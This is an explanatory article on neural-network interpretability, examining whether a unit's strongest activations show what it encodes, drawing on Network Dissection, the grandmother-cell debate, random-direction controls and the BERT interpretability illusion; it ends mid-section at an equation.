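# Whether a neural network unit's strongest responses show what it encodes

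## What does it mean to read a unit from its strongest responses?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights that govern each step, and nobody decides in advance what each part of the network should respond to. To find out, researchers often look for the inputs that produce a single component's largest outputs, then name the component after whatever those inputs share. If the top nine pictures all show dogs, they call it a "dog detector". The method is easy to apply and requires no theory of how the network works. But it relies on two assumptions that are easy to confuse: that a component's largest outputs are typical of it, and that a single component is the right place to look for a concept.

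### Layers, units and activations

A layer takes a list of numbers and outputs another list. In the simplest case, it computes each output by applying a fixed function to a weighted sum of the inputs. Image networks commonly use the rectified linear function, which replaces negative sums with zero. Each component of the layer's output is a unit, and its value for a particular input is its activation.

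Most image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, where a unit is a filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position of the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations called its activation map. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a classifier whose first layer has 96 filters, each seven pixels square, that move across a 224-by-224-pixel picture in steps of two. Filters in each later layer take the previous layer's maps as input, so deeper units depend on larger patches of the picture. Zeiler and Fergus found units for corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. A unit in a language model instead produces one activation for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

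AlexNet, an image classifier that many of these studies use, has 256 units in its fifth convolutional layer, and each unit produces a 13 by 13 map of activations for every picture. Over a reference dataset of 200,000 pictures, that gives nearly 34 million activations per unit. Their distribution typically has a great many values at or near zero and a thin tail of large ones. Reading a unit from its strongest responses means looking at the far end of that tail. The tail depends on the dataset as well as the unit, so a unit that encodes snow leopards will appear to encode something else if the dataset has no pictures of them. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) points out that a related method can likewise only show activations that occur in the sampled data.

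### Collecting top examples, or synthesising one

The most direct way to find a unit's strongest responses is to run the reference dataset through the network, sort the pictures by the unit's activation and keep the first few. Zeiler and Fergus kept nine per filter. A picture contains many things, though, and its rank alone does not show which of them raised the activation. They therefore traced each activation back to the pixels by setting all other activations in the layer to zero and running the network's operations approximately in reverse, layer by layer. For one filter in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common until this projection highlighted the grass in the background.

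Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, hid parts of each unit's top images to find which region caused the response. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a small patch hidden in a different place, and recorded how much the activation changed. They then showed paid workers the unit's 60 strongest images, cropped to the region that most affected the activation, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. About 60% of the units in each layer passed a threshold of 75% fitting images. The network had learned to classify scenes such as bedrooms and streets without object labels, yet the workers gave object names to many of its deeper units. This result did much to establish the idea that single units can be detectors.

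The alternative is to make the input. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called this activation maximisation. They held the trained weights $\theta$ fixed and searched for the image

$$x^* = \underset{\lVert x\rVert=\rho}{\arg\max}\; h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$ and $\rho$ fixes the overall size of the pixel values (otherwise the search could simply turn up the contrast). The search starts from random pixels, computes the direction in which a small change to the image raises the activation fastest, takes a step that way and repeats until the activation hardly rises any more. Erhan and colleagues also stated the reasoning behind the whole practice, and stated it modestly: the pattern that excites a unit most "could be a good first-order representation" of what the unit does. They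 had some evidence for their own case. From nine random starting points the search mostly arrived at roughly the same image, so a unit's response seemed to have one dominant peak. But these were small networks, trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels square.

In larger networks, plain gradient ascent produces images full of fine-grained noise that activate the unit strongly but contain nothing a person recognises. *Feature Visualization* (2017) surveys the remedies, such as penalising high frequencies, or shifting and rotating the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive. It argues that synthesis is useful because it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. However, the search usually returns one extreme example, whereas a dataset also contains inputs that activate the unit moderately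 or barely, though most people who use top examples don't examine these.

### Network Dissection, step by step

Having people look at pictures is impractical for networks with many thousands of units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the human viewers with a dataset and a score, and its procedure became the standard way to read units from their strongest responses in image networks.

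The dataset, Broden, combines several collections of pictures that people had labelled, mostly pixel by pixel. It covers scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials and textures, plus eleven colour names that a program assigned. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer account of the method, counts 1,197 concepts in all. The procedure for each unit $k$ is as follows.

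1. Pass every Broden image $x$ through the network and store the unit's activation map $A_k(x)$.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring positions. Call the result $S_k(x)$.
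4. Turn it into a binary mask $M_k(x)$ that is "on" wherever $S_k(x) \geq T_k$ and "off" everywhere else.
5. Compare the mask with the region $L_c(x)$ that people labelled as concept $c$, and compute the intersection over union across the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

6. Count the unit as a detector for $c$ if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep only the one with the highest score.

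The threshold is strict. On a map of 169 positions, 0.5% is less than one position per picture on average, and step 4 discards every difference among the other 99.5% of activations. The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose lamps cover 10,000 pixels in the dataset, a unit's mask covers 5,000, and 1,000 pixels lie in both. The union is 14,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.07, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, although four fifths of its mask falls on other things and it misses nine tenths of the lamp pixels. Bau and colleagues chose 0.04 for comparing networks, and other cut-offs changed how many detectors they found but left the ranking of the networks stable. The exact value therefore matters little for that purpose, but it can affect whether a particular unit counts as a detector.

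Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. Raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's fifth layer, among units that people had found interpretable, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. In any layer, a unit that responds cleanly to something Broden does not name scores badly. The votes support the labels only as descriptions of a unit's strongest responses, because neither the raters nor the algorithm examined responses below the threshold.

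### One unit per concept, or many

Giving each unit one label treats the layer as a local code, in which each unit stands for one concept. In a distributed code, a concept is a pattern over several units, and each of those units takes part in several concepts. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares units to letters, which can spell every English word but carry meaning only when combined into words. One reason to expect something like a distributed code is capacity, since a local code with 256 units has room for only 256 concepts. More generally, Knauer and Rodner (2026) note in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* that a layer with fewer units than independent concepts cannot give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Bau and colleagues expected concepts often to align with combinations of units, and did not claim that their networks used a purely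 local code. They set out to measure how much of the alignment was with single units.

Neuroscientists had debated the same choice for decades under the name "grandmother cell". Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the term to a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a surgeon removes some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother, and the patient loses the idea of her but still remembers the blintzes she cooked. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed such cells in 1967. The hypothesis allows many identical cells for one grandmother, so losing one or two may not matter. It excludes ensemble coding, in which one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and a third to several different old women, and only the pattern across them identifies your grandmother.

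Recordings have not clearly supported either side. Gross and his colleagues found neurons in monkeys that fired selectively to faces, but even the most selective usually fired more weakly to a variety of other faces. The best-known human example is a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and not to dozens of other people and places. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch report that when they showed more pictures related to Aniston the next day, the same neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A cell that has fired to only one person might also fire to something the experimenters did not show, and the three researchers prefer the term "concept cells". They estimate that one concept activates at most about a million of the roughly billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe, and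 possibly a hundred times fewer, which is a small fraction but still many neurons.

The disagreement is partly about words, and the discovery did not end it. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, sides with those who hold that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. *Grandmother cells* (2016) objects that nobody has been reported to lose the ability to recognise just one familiar object, though such a loss would be unlikely if each cell had thousands of scattered duplicates. A recent review, *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026), holds that concept cells in the medial temporal lobe coexist with more distributed representations in the neocortex. Knauer and Rodner searched for grandmother cells in TabPFN, a network for tables of data, using medical records with diagnostic codes as the concepts. Most units were not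 selective for any code. The most selective unit scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means that a unit is associated with only one concept, and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cells.

### Two questions that come apart

Network Dissection's single score depends on two assumptions, either of which can hold when the other fails. The method keeps only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, which assumes that the unit's strongest responses represent its behaviour. It also scores units one at a time, which assumes that each concept is encoded in a single unit, when it may be spread across many.

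Imagine a unit that responds to every dog and to nothing else, in a layer where no other unit carries any information about dogs. Its activation is 10 for a golden retriever in close-up and 4 for all other dogs. The top examples are all golden retrievers, and a researcher who names the unit after them is wrong about most of what it does. Yet this unit alone encodes the concept "dog", and a threshold of 3 identifies every dog without error. *Feature Visualization* describes a milder version of the mistake, in which a single synthesised image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, their common element was fur texture, and one of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and surface.

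A network could have three units, one for table lamps, one for chandeliers and one for street lamps, each with an activation of zero for everything else. The top examples would correctly describe each unit over its whole range. But no single unit would stand for "lamp", and a search for the best lamp unit would return one of the three and miss the other two kinds. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found something close to this in their scene network, which had six units for lamps, each tuned to a particular type, and fifteen for buildings. Their workers named those units from the 60 strongest images, so the result is better evidence of how the network divides up lamps than of what the six units do at lower activations.

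The two assumptions also need different tests. Researchers can check whether strong responses are representative by looking at the same unit's weaker ones, but to find out where a concept belongs they have to compare single units with combinations of units. Bau and colleagues began this comparison by rotating a layer's axes to see whether the original units were easier to label than random mixtures of them. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi argued in 2018 that both assumptions behind the usual practice are wrong, because the strongest responses favour cases that are easy to read and most concepts take several units to encode.

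## Why would the strongest responses favour easy-to-read cases?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, accept that earlier studies found clear correlations between units and concepts, but object to how those studies found them. Researchers who look mainly at extremal responses, the activations in the far upper tail of a unit's distribution, may find cases that are easy to interpret but don't represent the layer's average behaviour. Even if the method is biased in this way, any particular label could still be correct.

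Fong and Vedaldi write mostly about which inputs researchers look at, but the choice of units and labels can introduce a similar bias. Researchers often choose to show or test units whose top examples look clean, and they label each unit with the best match from whatever list of concepts they have. Any of these choices can make a layer look tidier than it is.

### Looking only at the tail

A unit computes a weighted sum, so several concepts can each add to its activation. Suppose a unit gives weight 1 to concept A and weight 0.4 to each of five other concepts:

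$$a = s_A + 0.4\,(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5)$$

Each $s$ is the strength of a concept in the input, and is zero if the concept is absent. Concept A occurs in 1% of inputs and each of the others in 5%, independently of one another. When a concept is present, its strength is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Of 10,000 photographs run through this unit, 100 contain A. The activation is zero when all six concepts are absent, which happens with probability $0.99 \times 0.95^5 \approx 0.766$, so about 2,340 photographs activate the unit. Only about 4% of those contain A.

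By contrast, about 93% of the activations above 0.8 involve A. A can produce such an activation alone if its strength exceeds 0.8, and it needs less strength if another concept is also present, so about 25 of the 100 photographs with A exceed 0.8. Without A, two other concepts at full strength only just reach 0.8, so at least three have to occur together. They do so with enough strength in about 2 of the remaining 9,900 photographs.

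A has the largest weight, so the unit is in one sense an A detector, as anyone who looked at those 27 photographs would conclude. But A supplies only about 9% of the unit's total activation over the whole set. Of the photographs that activate the unit, 92% do so at less than 0.4, and fewer than 2% of those contain A. The exact cut-off for the strongest responses doesn't matter much. In the top 0.5% of photographs, where activations are above roughly 0.68, A's share is still about 73%.

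*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) gives a real example in neuron 136, which responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs. Methods that explained only the top activations missed its response to dogs.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, recorded AlexNet's activations for 721,536 pictures that it had classified correctly. Of the 60 pictures that most strongly activated unit 1199 in the sixth layer, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, well above the 75% that earlier work had required of an object detector. However, those 59 were only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 Monarchs produced an activation of exactly zero. Across pictures of all kinds, about 597,000 produced zero, leaving roughly 125,000 that activated the unit to some degree. Only about 1% of those were Monarchs.

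Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than elsewhere, and that "Monarch detector" is the wrong description. Their standard for a detector is demanding. Only one picture in 580 shows a Monarch, so even a low false-alarm rate will produce more false alarms than hits. They also report informedness, which is the share of Monarchs above a threshold plus the share of other pictures below it, minus one. At its best threshold the unit scored 0.82 out of 1, so its activation carries a lot of information about Monarchs. It would still be a mistake to infer from the top 60 pictures what the other 125,000 look like.

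### Keeping the best label

Network Dissection scores each unit over a whole dataset, so it catches some misleading cases. When Zhou and colleagues tested random mixtures of units in their longer account of the method, the top patches for one mixture looked like a very consistent set of heads, but its IoU over the dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. However, the score still depends on a mask that covers only the 0.5% of positions where the unit responds most strongly, which has some odd consequences.

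Let a concept cover a share $c$ of all positions and the mask a share $m = 0.005$, and let $i$ be the share that lies in both. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{i}{c + m - i}, \qquad \text{so an IoU of 0.04 requires} \qquad i = \frac{0.04\,(c+m)}{1.04}.$$

For a concept that covers 1% of positions, $i$ is 0.058% of positions, or about 11.5% of the mask and 5.8% of the concept. A unit can therefore be labelled "dog" even though almost 90% of its strongest responses fall on something else and they miss 94% of the dog area.

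Common concepts have the opposite problem. The overlap can't be larger than the unit's mask, which covers 0.5% of positions, so the IoU for a concept that covers 5% of positions can't exceed $0.5/5 = 0.1$. If that concept were "dog", even a unit that was active on every dog pixel and nowhere else would score no higher, because the threshold would discard nine tenths of its correct responses.

| Share of positions the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept for an IoU of 0.04 | Share of the concept that the mask must cover |
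|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% | 23% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4% |

These figures are slightly idealised because Bau and colleagues sum only over pictures with at least one label in the same category as the concept being tested, such as objects or materials. The mask's share of those pictures can differ from 0.5%. The limit is still severe for colours. Every pixel gets one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of positions, and a perfect unit for it would score about 0.055.

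A label does indicate a real association between a unit and a concept. A mask placed at random would put about 1% of its area on a concept that covers 1% of positions, and a unit needs more than eleven times that share to pass the cut-off. But the label is weak evidence that the unit detects the concept, and even weaker evidence that it detects nothing else.

Keeping only the highest-scoring label also leaves information out, because some units have no single best description. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that activates on both horses and dogs, and another that activates on white ellipsoids and jets. A label can also be more specific than the evidence supports, because the program has to choose from a list of concepts. For one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the program chose "crosswalk". Crosswalks have horizontal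 lines, but a reader who saw only the label would think the network had a unit for crosswalks.

### Choosing which units to test

The human test of Network Dissection is easy to misread for a similar reason, because the 71% acceptance rate in AlexNet's fifth layer covers only 194 of the layer's 256 units. Three people had written short phrases for each unit after looking at its top image patches. Other raters then judged whether the agreed phrase was valid, and Bau and colleagues included only units with a valid phrase in the comparison.

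The test first selected units whose top images had a common theme that people could name, then graded each label on 15 top images. About 138 units, or 54% of the layer, had an acceptable label. Some of the 62 excluded units might also have had acceptable labels, but this seems unlikely for many of them because people had already failed to find a phrase that fitted. The same calculation for the first layer gives about 21 acceptable labels for 96 units.

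Even among the selected units, the average depends on the mix of concept types. Zhou and colleagues break the 194 units down by type. Raters accepted the labels of the 114 object units 75% of the time, compared with 39% for the 23 texture units.

Bau and colleagues had to leave out units that people can't describe, because they wanted to compare automatic labels with human ones. It would therefore be misleading to quote 71% as the share of all units in a layer that the method explains. An earlier study of a scene classifier by Zhou and colleagues has the same limitation. It counted how many units stand for objects, textures or colours only among those that passed the 75% test, which left out around 40% of each layer.

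In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of units distorts the results. They showed people images that strongly activated a unit and asked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. People did slightly better on units hand-picked as especially interpretable than on units chosen at random, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. This is only limited evidence against such a distortion, because the experiment had ten participants, the hand-picked units all came from one type of branch in the network, and the new images were also extreme cases.

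A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, drew 84 units at random from each of nine image networks. People shown photographs as examples chose the right image about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme test images with images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and accuracy dropped sharply. The units and the example images were the same in both conditions. This suggests that how readable units look depends more on the choice of inputs than on the choice of units.

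Choosing the most interpretable units doesn't remove the problem either. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces another automatic labelling method, looks at such units in one layer from each of two networks. The units' descriptions matched the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% began to show concepts only slightly related to the description. Descriptions of colours and other simple concepts fit these wider samples better.

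### Scoring one picture at a time

Network Dissection adds up the overlaps and unions from all the pictures and divides only at the end. Fong and Vedaldi call the result the set IoU, and compute a separate score for each picture as well:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{ind}}(x, c) = \frac{|M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{|M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Two units can have the same set IoU but very different scores on individual pictures. For example, ten pictures might each contain a dog that covers 1,000 pixels. One unit's mask covers 100 pixels of every dog and nothing else. Another unit's mask covers exactly the whole dog in one picture and is empty in the other nine. Both have a set IoU of 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, which is well above the cut-off for a detector. But the first unit scores 0.1 on every picture, while the second scores 1 on one picture and 0 on the rest. Someone who looked at the top examples would see a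 perfect outline of a dog for the second unit and would probably prefer it.

Fong and Vedaldi plotted the per-picture scores for dogs and for trains, using the best single unit in AlexNet's fifth layer for each concept. Every picture contained the concept, yet many scores were exactly zero. They write that the set IoU does not consider such pictures. This is a little too strong, because a missed dog still adds its area to the union and so lowers the set IoU. But the set IoU can't distinguish a unit that finds a small part of every dog from one that finds a few dogs and misses the rest.

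A score of zero often arises because no activation in the picture exceeds the unit's threshold, which leaves the mask empty. The unit might still have responded moderately to every one of those dogs, just below the threshold. Because the threshold lets through less than one position per picture on average, we should expect many empty masks. Fong and Vedaldi conclude only that a single unit does not consistently fire strongly on a concept, and the zeros don't support a stronger conclusion. They are good evidence against judging a unit by its strongest responses, but much weaker evidence that the unit carries no information about the missed dogs.

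Fong and Vedaldi also propose a different way to choose which pictures to publish. They sort all the non-zero per-picture scores for a concept and automatically select an example at each decile, from the worst tenth to the best, so readers see the mask on poor and middling cases as well as the best ones. For dogs and airplanes, the masks of the best single unit were interpretable only at the higher deciles, while masks from a learned combination of units were informative for most examples, even at the lowest decile.

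This is a fairer display than a row of top examples, but it is limited as evidence. It covers only two concepts, and Fong and Vedaldi judged the masks by eye, without independent raters. Leaving out the zeros also makes the single unit look better than it was. The method ranks pictures by how well the mask matches the concept, so it shows how the unit responds to dogs but not what else activates it. To find that out, a researcher would have to sample pictures at each decile of the unit's activations.

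### When strong responses are good evidence

A reasonable argument for looking at a unit's strongest responses is that they have the best signal-to-noise ratio. A unit adds up many contributions, and some of them are probably accidental, as when a fold in a curtain looks slightly like a dog's ear. One or more of these accidents could cause a weak activation, but they are much less likely to cause a strong one. A strong activation is therefore more likely to come from something that training fitted the unit to detect. On this view, adding weaker examples would only obscure a label that is already clear from the top examples.

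The unit with weights of 1 and 0.4 partly supports this. The chance that A is present rises from under 2% for activations below 0.4 to 93% for those above 0.8, so a strong activation is the unit's best evidence that a photograph contains A. But calling the unit an A detector also implies that A usually produces a strong activation, when only 25% of the photographs with A exceed 0.8. It also implies that a weak activation is a weaker sign of A, when it almost always means that one of the other five concepts is present.

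If the weight of those five concepts were 0.05 instead of 0.4, together they could contribute at most 0.25. Every activation above 0.25 would then involve A, and about 76% of the photographs with A would exceed that level. The next layer could use a negative offset to remove everything below it and keep a clean signal for A. Naming the unit after its top examples would then be right for practical purposes. Yet A would still be in only 4% of the photographs that activate the unit, so that percentage alone can't show that a label is wrong. It also matters how large the other responses are and whether later layers use them.

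The defence holds if strong and weak responses have the same cause at different strengths, or if the weak ones are too small to affect what the network does. Gale and colleagues cite an example from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Some units in these networks had a higher activation for every word with a particular letter than for any word without it. A researcher could look at such a unit's top examples, or at everything above a threshold between the two groups of words, and reach the same conclusion. Gale and colleagues examined more than 5,000 units in AlexNet and found none like this. In the unit that came closest, at least one picture of something else produced a stronger activation than 92% of the pictures of Monarch butterflies. They note that the recurrent networks were far smaller, which might explain the difference.

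A smooth tail in the distribution of activations is weak evidence that the condition holds, because a mixture of concepts can produce one too. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.4, A dominates the highest activations without forming a peak of its own. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate peak, which might have appeared if the weak responses had a different cause. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so they expected images at the 99th percentile to reflect much the same behaviour as the most extreme ones, but people were less accurate with the 99th-percentile images.

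Researchers also focus on the strongest responses partly for convenience. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) notes that algorithms of this kind could in principle describe any range of activations, but that earlier work had applied them only to exceptionally high ones. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) accepts that this restriction makes the analysis manageable, but describes a classifier with a known bias that the restriction would hide. The classifier had learned to link a class with something that merely tended to appear with it, and this link was visible in examples that activated the output unit moderately but not in those that activated it most. An output unit's moderate activations are hard to dismiss as noise because they are the network's less confident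 predictions.

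## Does a common theme in the top examples show what a unit encodes?

Naming a unit after the theme of its top examples requires a control, because the theme is poor evidence about the unit if examples picked another way share a theme just as often. As a control, researchers have replaced the unit with a random mixture of all the units in its layer.

Such a mixture is a direction, which is a list of weights with one for each unit. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of a layer's activations for an input $x$, and $v$ the list of weights. The direction's activation for that input is the weighted sum

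$$\langle \phi(x), v\rangle = \sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

A single unit is the direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so the same search finds top examples for both.

### Random directions also have themes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made this comparison in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, using pictures that the networks had not seen in training. In the digit network, the top pictures for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, and they described the unit as sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom. The top pictures for one random direction were almost all 5s. In AlexNet, the top pictures for random directions also looked about as coherent as those for units. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer encodes, and that the information lies in the whole space of activations.

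The evidence for this was informal. Szegedy and colleagues showed a few rows of pictures and judged them by eye, without counts or independent raters. Some of their descriptions are also loose. They labelled the row of 5s "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", but a 5 has both. Still, even a few coherent rows from random directions are a problem for anyone who relies on coherence alone. Either a layer has readable concepts in almost every direction, or a row of top pictures can look coherent when the direction encodes nothing in particular.

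### Rotating the axes of an image network

Bau and colleagues took the 2013 result as their default assumption and tested it with Network Dissection by replacing the units with random directions. If readable concepts appear in most directions, about as many detectors should remain, though perhaps for different concepts. If training has lined up particular concepts with particular units, most of the detectors should disappear.

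Bau and colleagues used the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes. They chose a random rotation $Q$ of the 256-dimensional space and replaced the layer's output $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$. Each new axis is then a weighted sum of all 256 units, with positive and negative weights whose typical size is $1/\sqrt{256}$, or one sixteenth. A unit that responded only to dogs would contribute about a sixteenth of its activation to any one new axis, added to the contributions of the other 255 units. They then scored the new axes as if they were units and counted the distinct concepts that had at least one detector.

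The count fell by 80%. With partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), the count declined as the rotation grew.

The rotation didn't remove any information from the layer. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then a version that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the original output:

$$g\big(Q^{\top}(Qf(x))\big) = g(f(x)).$$

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to use the rotated representation. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one for scenes and one for objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both. The drop was larger in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

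This is much better evidence than rows of pictures, and it counts against the idea that units are no different from random directions. But random directions still kept about a fifth of the detectors. Losing 80% of the detectors also doesn't mean losing 80% of the overlap with concepts, because a detector drops out of the count if its IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.03. And the test compares units only with random directions, so it can't show whether a carefully chosen direction would match a concept better than the best unit does.

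The alignment may also depend on how the network is trained. Batch normalisation rescales activations during training. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet that used it, although that network was slightly more accurate (50.5% against about 50.0% without it). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network's axes to rotate as it learns.

### An illusion in BERT

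A similar experiment on a language model gave the opposite result. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for readable neurons in BERT, a 2018 model that turns text into lists of numbers. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each input, and researchers often treat the marker's final list of 768 numbers as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues called each position in this list a neuron.

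Neuron 221's top sentences shared a clear theme in each of three corpora, but the theme was different each time. On Quora, they were questions about the meaning of a song, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had only one of these corpora would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron encoded the theme they saw.

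To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and recorded any property the sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the ten were top examples or chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither found one | They disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
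| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random draw from the corpus | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns in the top examples were mostly real, since annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in randomly drawn sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and in both cases nearly seven of the ten top sentences fitted the pattern. The patterns also changed with the corpus. After Bolukbasi and colleagues merged descriptions that meant the same thing, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora.

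With samples this small, the estimates are rough. For the 25 neurons, a true rate anywhere between about 61% and 91% would be consistent with the result, so neurons could be noticeably better or worse than random directions. The counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, which suggests that each of the 25 sets was one neuron in one corpus. The average of 2.5 patterns may come from fewer than 25 separate neurons. The contrast with random draws is large enough to hold despite these doubts. How far the result extends within BERT is less certain, because Bolukbasi and colleagues checked earlier layers only informally.

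### How a theme can appear without a concept

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 topics with 200 sentences on each, and a sentence's position depends mostly on its topic. Along a random direction, the topic averages might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while sentences on the same topic differ by only about 0.05. The highest topic average would typically be near 3.2 and the next near 2.9, so the top ten sentences would usually all be about one topic. A reader would see a clear theme along this direction and along almost any other. But the direction barely separates the highest topic from the next, and the theme would be different in a corpus with different topics.

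One test of whether the theme comes from a local cluster compared each top sentence's distances to the other top sentences with its distances to its nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space. If the theme does come from a local cluster, the two sets of distances should be similar. They were more similar for directions with a pattern than for those without one. This difference was statistically significant across all four corpora combined (p = 0.0004), but not at the usual 5% level in two of them individually.

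A neuron's top examples share a theme because they lie close together in BERT's space, and the theme changes between corpora because the corpora differ. The four corpora occupy such distinct regions of that space that a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. In some cases, the corpus with the highest activations may be the only one that reveals the neuron's real preference. But for 38% of the comparisons between two corpora on the same neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped, so neither corpus clearly contained the true maximum.

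A few odd sentences were not solely responsible for the illusion, which persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 1% of sentences, and even the most distant 10%. On Quora, that 1% had filled 48% of all top places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. Annotators' imagination probably contributed too, since the number of patterns each annotator found per direction ranged from about 0.6 to 1.6.

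Some of BERT's neurons do track the same words in all four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, this held for 23% to 30% of all neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, compared with about 0.5% expected from unrelated corpora with the same individual rates. The words involved most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which few people would notice as the theme of ten sentences.

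### Why the image and BERT results can both hold

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Szegedy's group and the BERT annotators looked for a visible theme among about ten top examples, while Network Dissection counts units whose responses overlap a labelled concept across a whole dataset. A direction can do well on one test and worse on the other, as happened with the random mixture that appeared to detect heads. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement about AlexNet, since the 2013 comparison and the rotation test used the same type of network, though not necessarily the same layer.

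BERT also differs from AlexNet in what counts as a unit. AlexNet applies the rectified linear function to each unit separately, which gives the original axes, one per unit, a special role. Suppose two units have weighted sums of 3 and −3. The function keeps the 3 and replaces the −3 with zero. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the sums become about 4.2 and 0, which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −3 instead of 3 and 0. Because rotation changes the result, training can favor some axes over others.

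The BERT neurons are positions in a list of numbers that the model passes on without any such function. The next step multiplies the list $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and adjusted weights can absorb any rotation:

$$(WQ^{\top})(Qh) = Wh.$$

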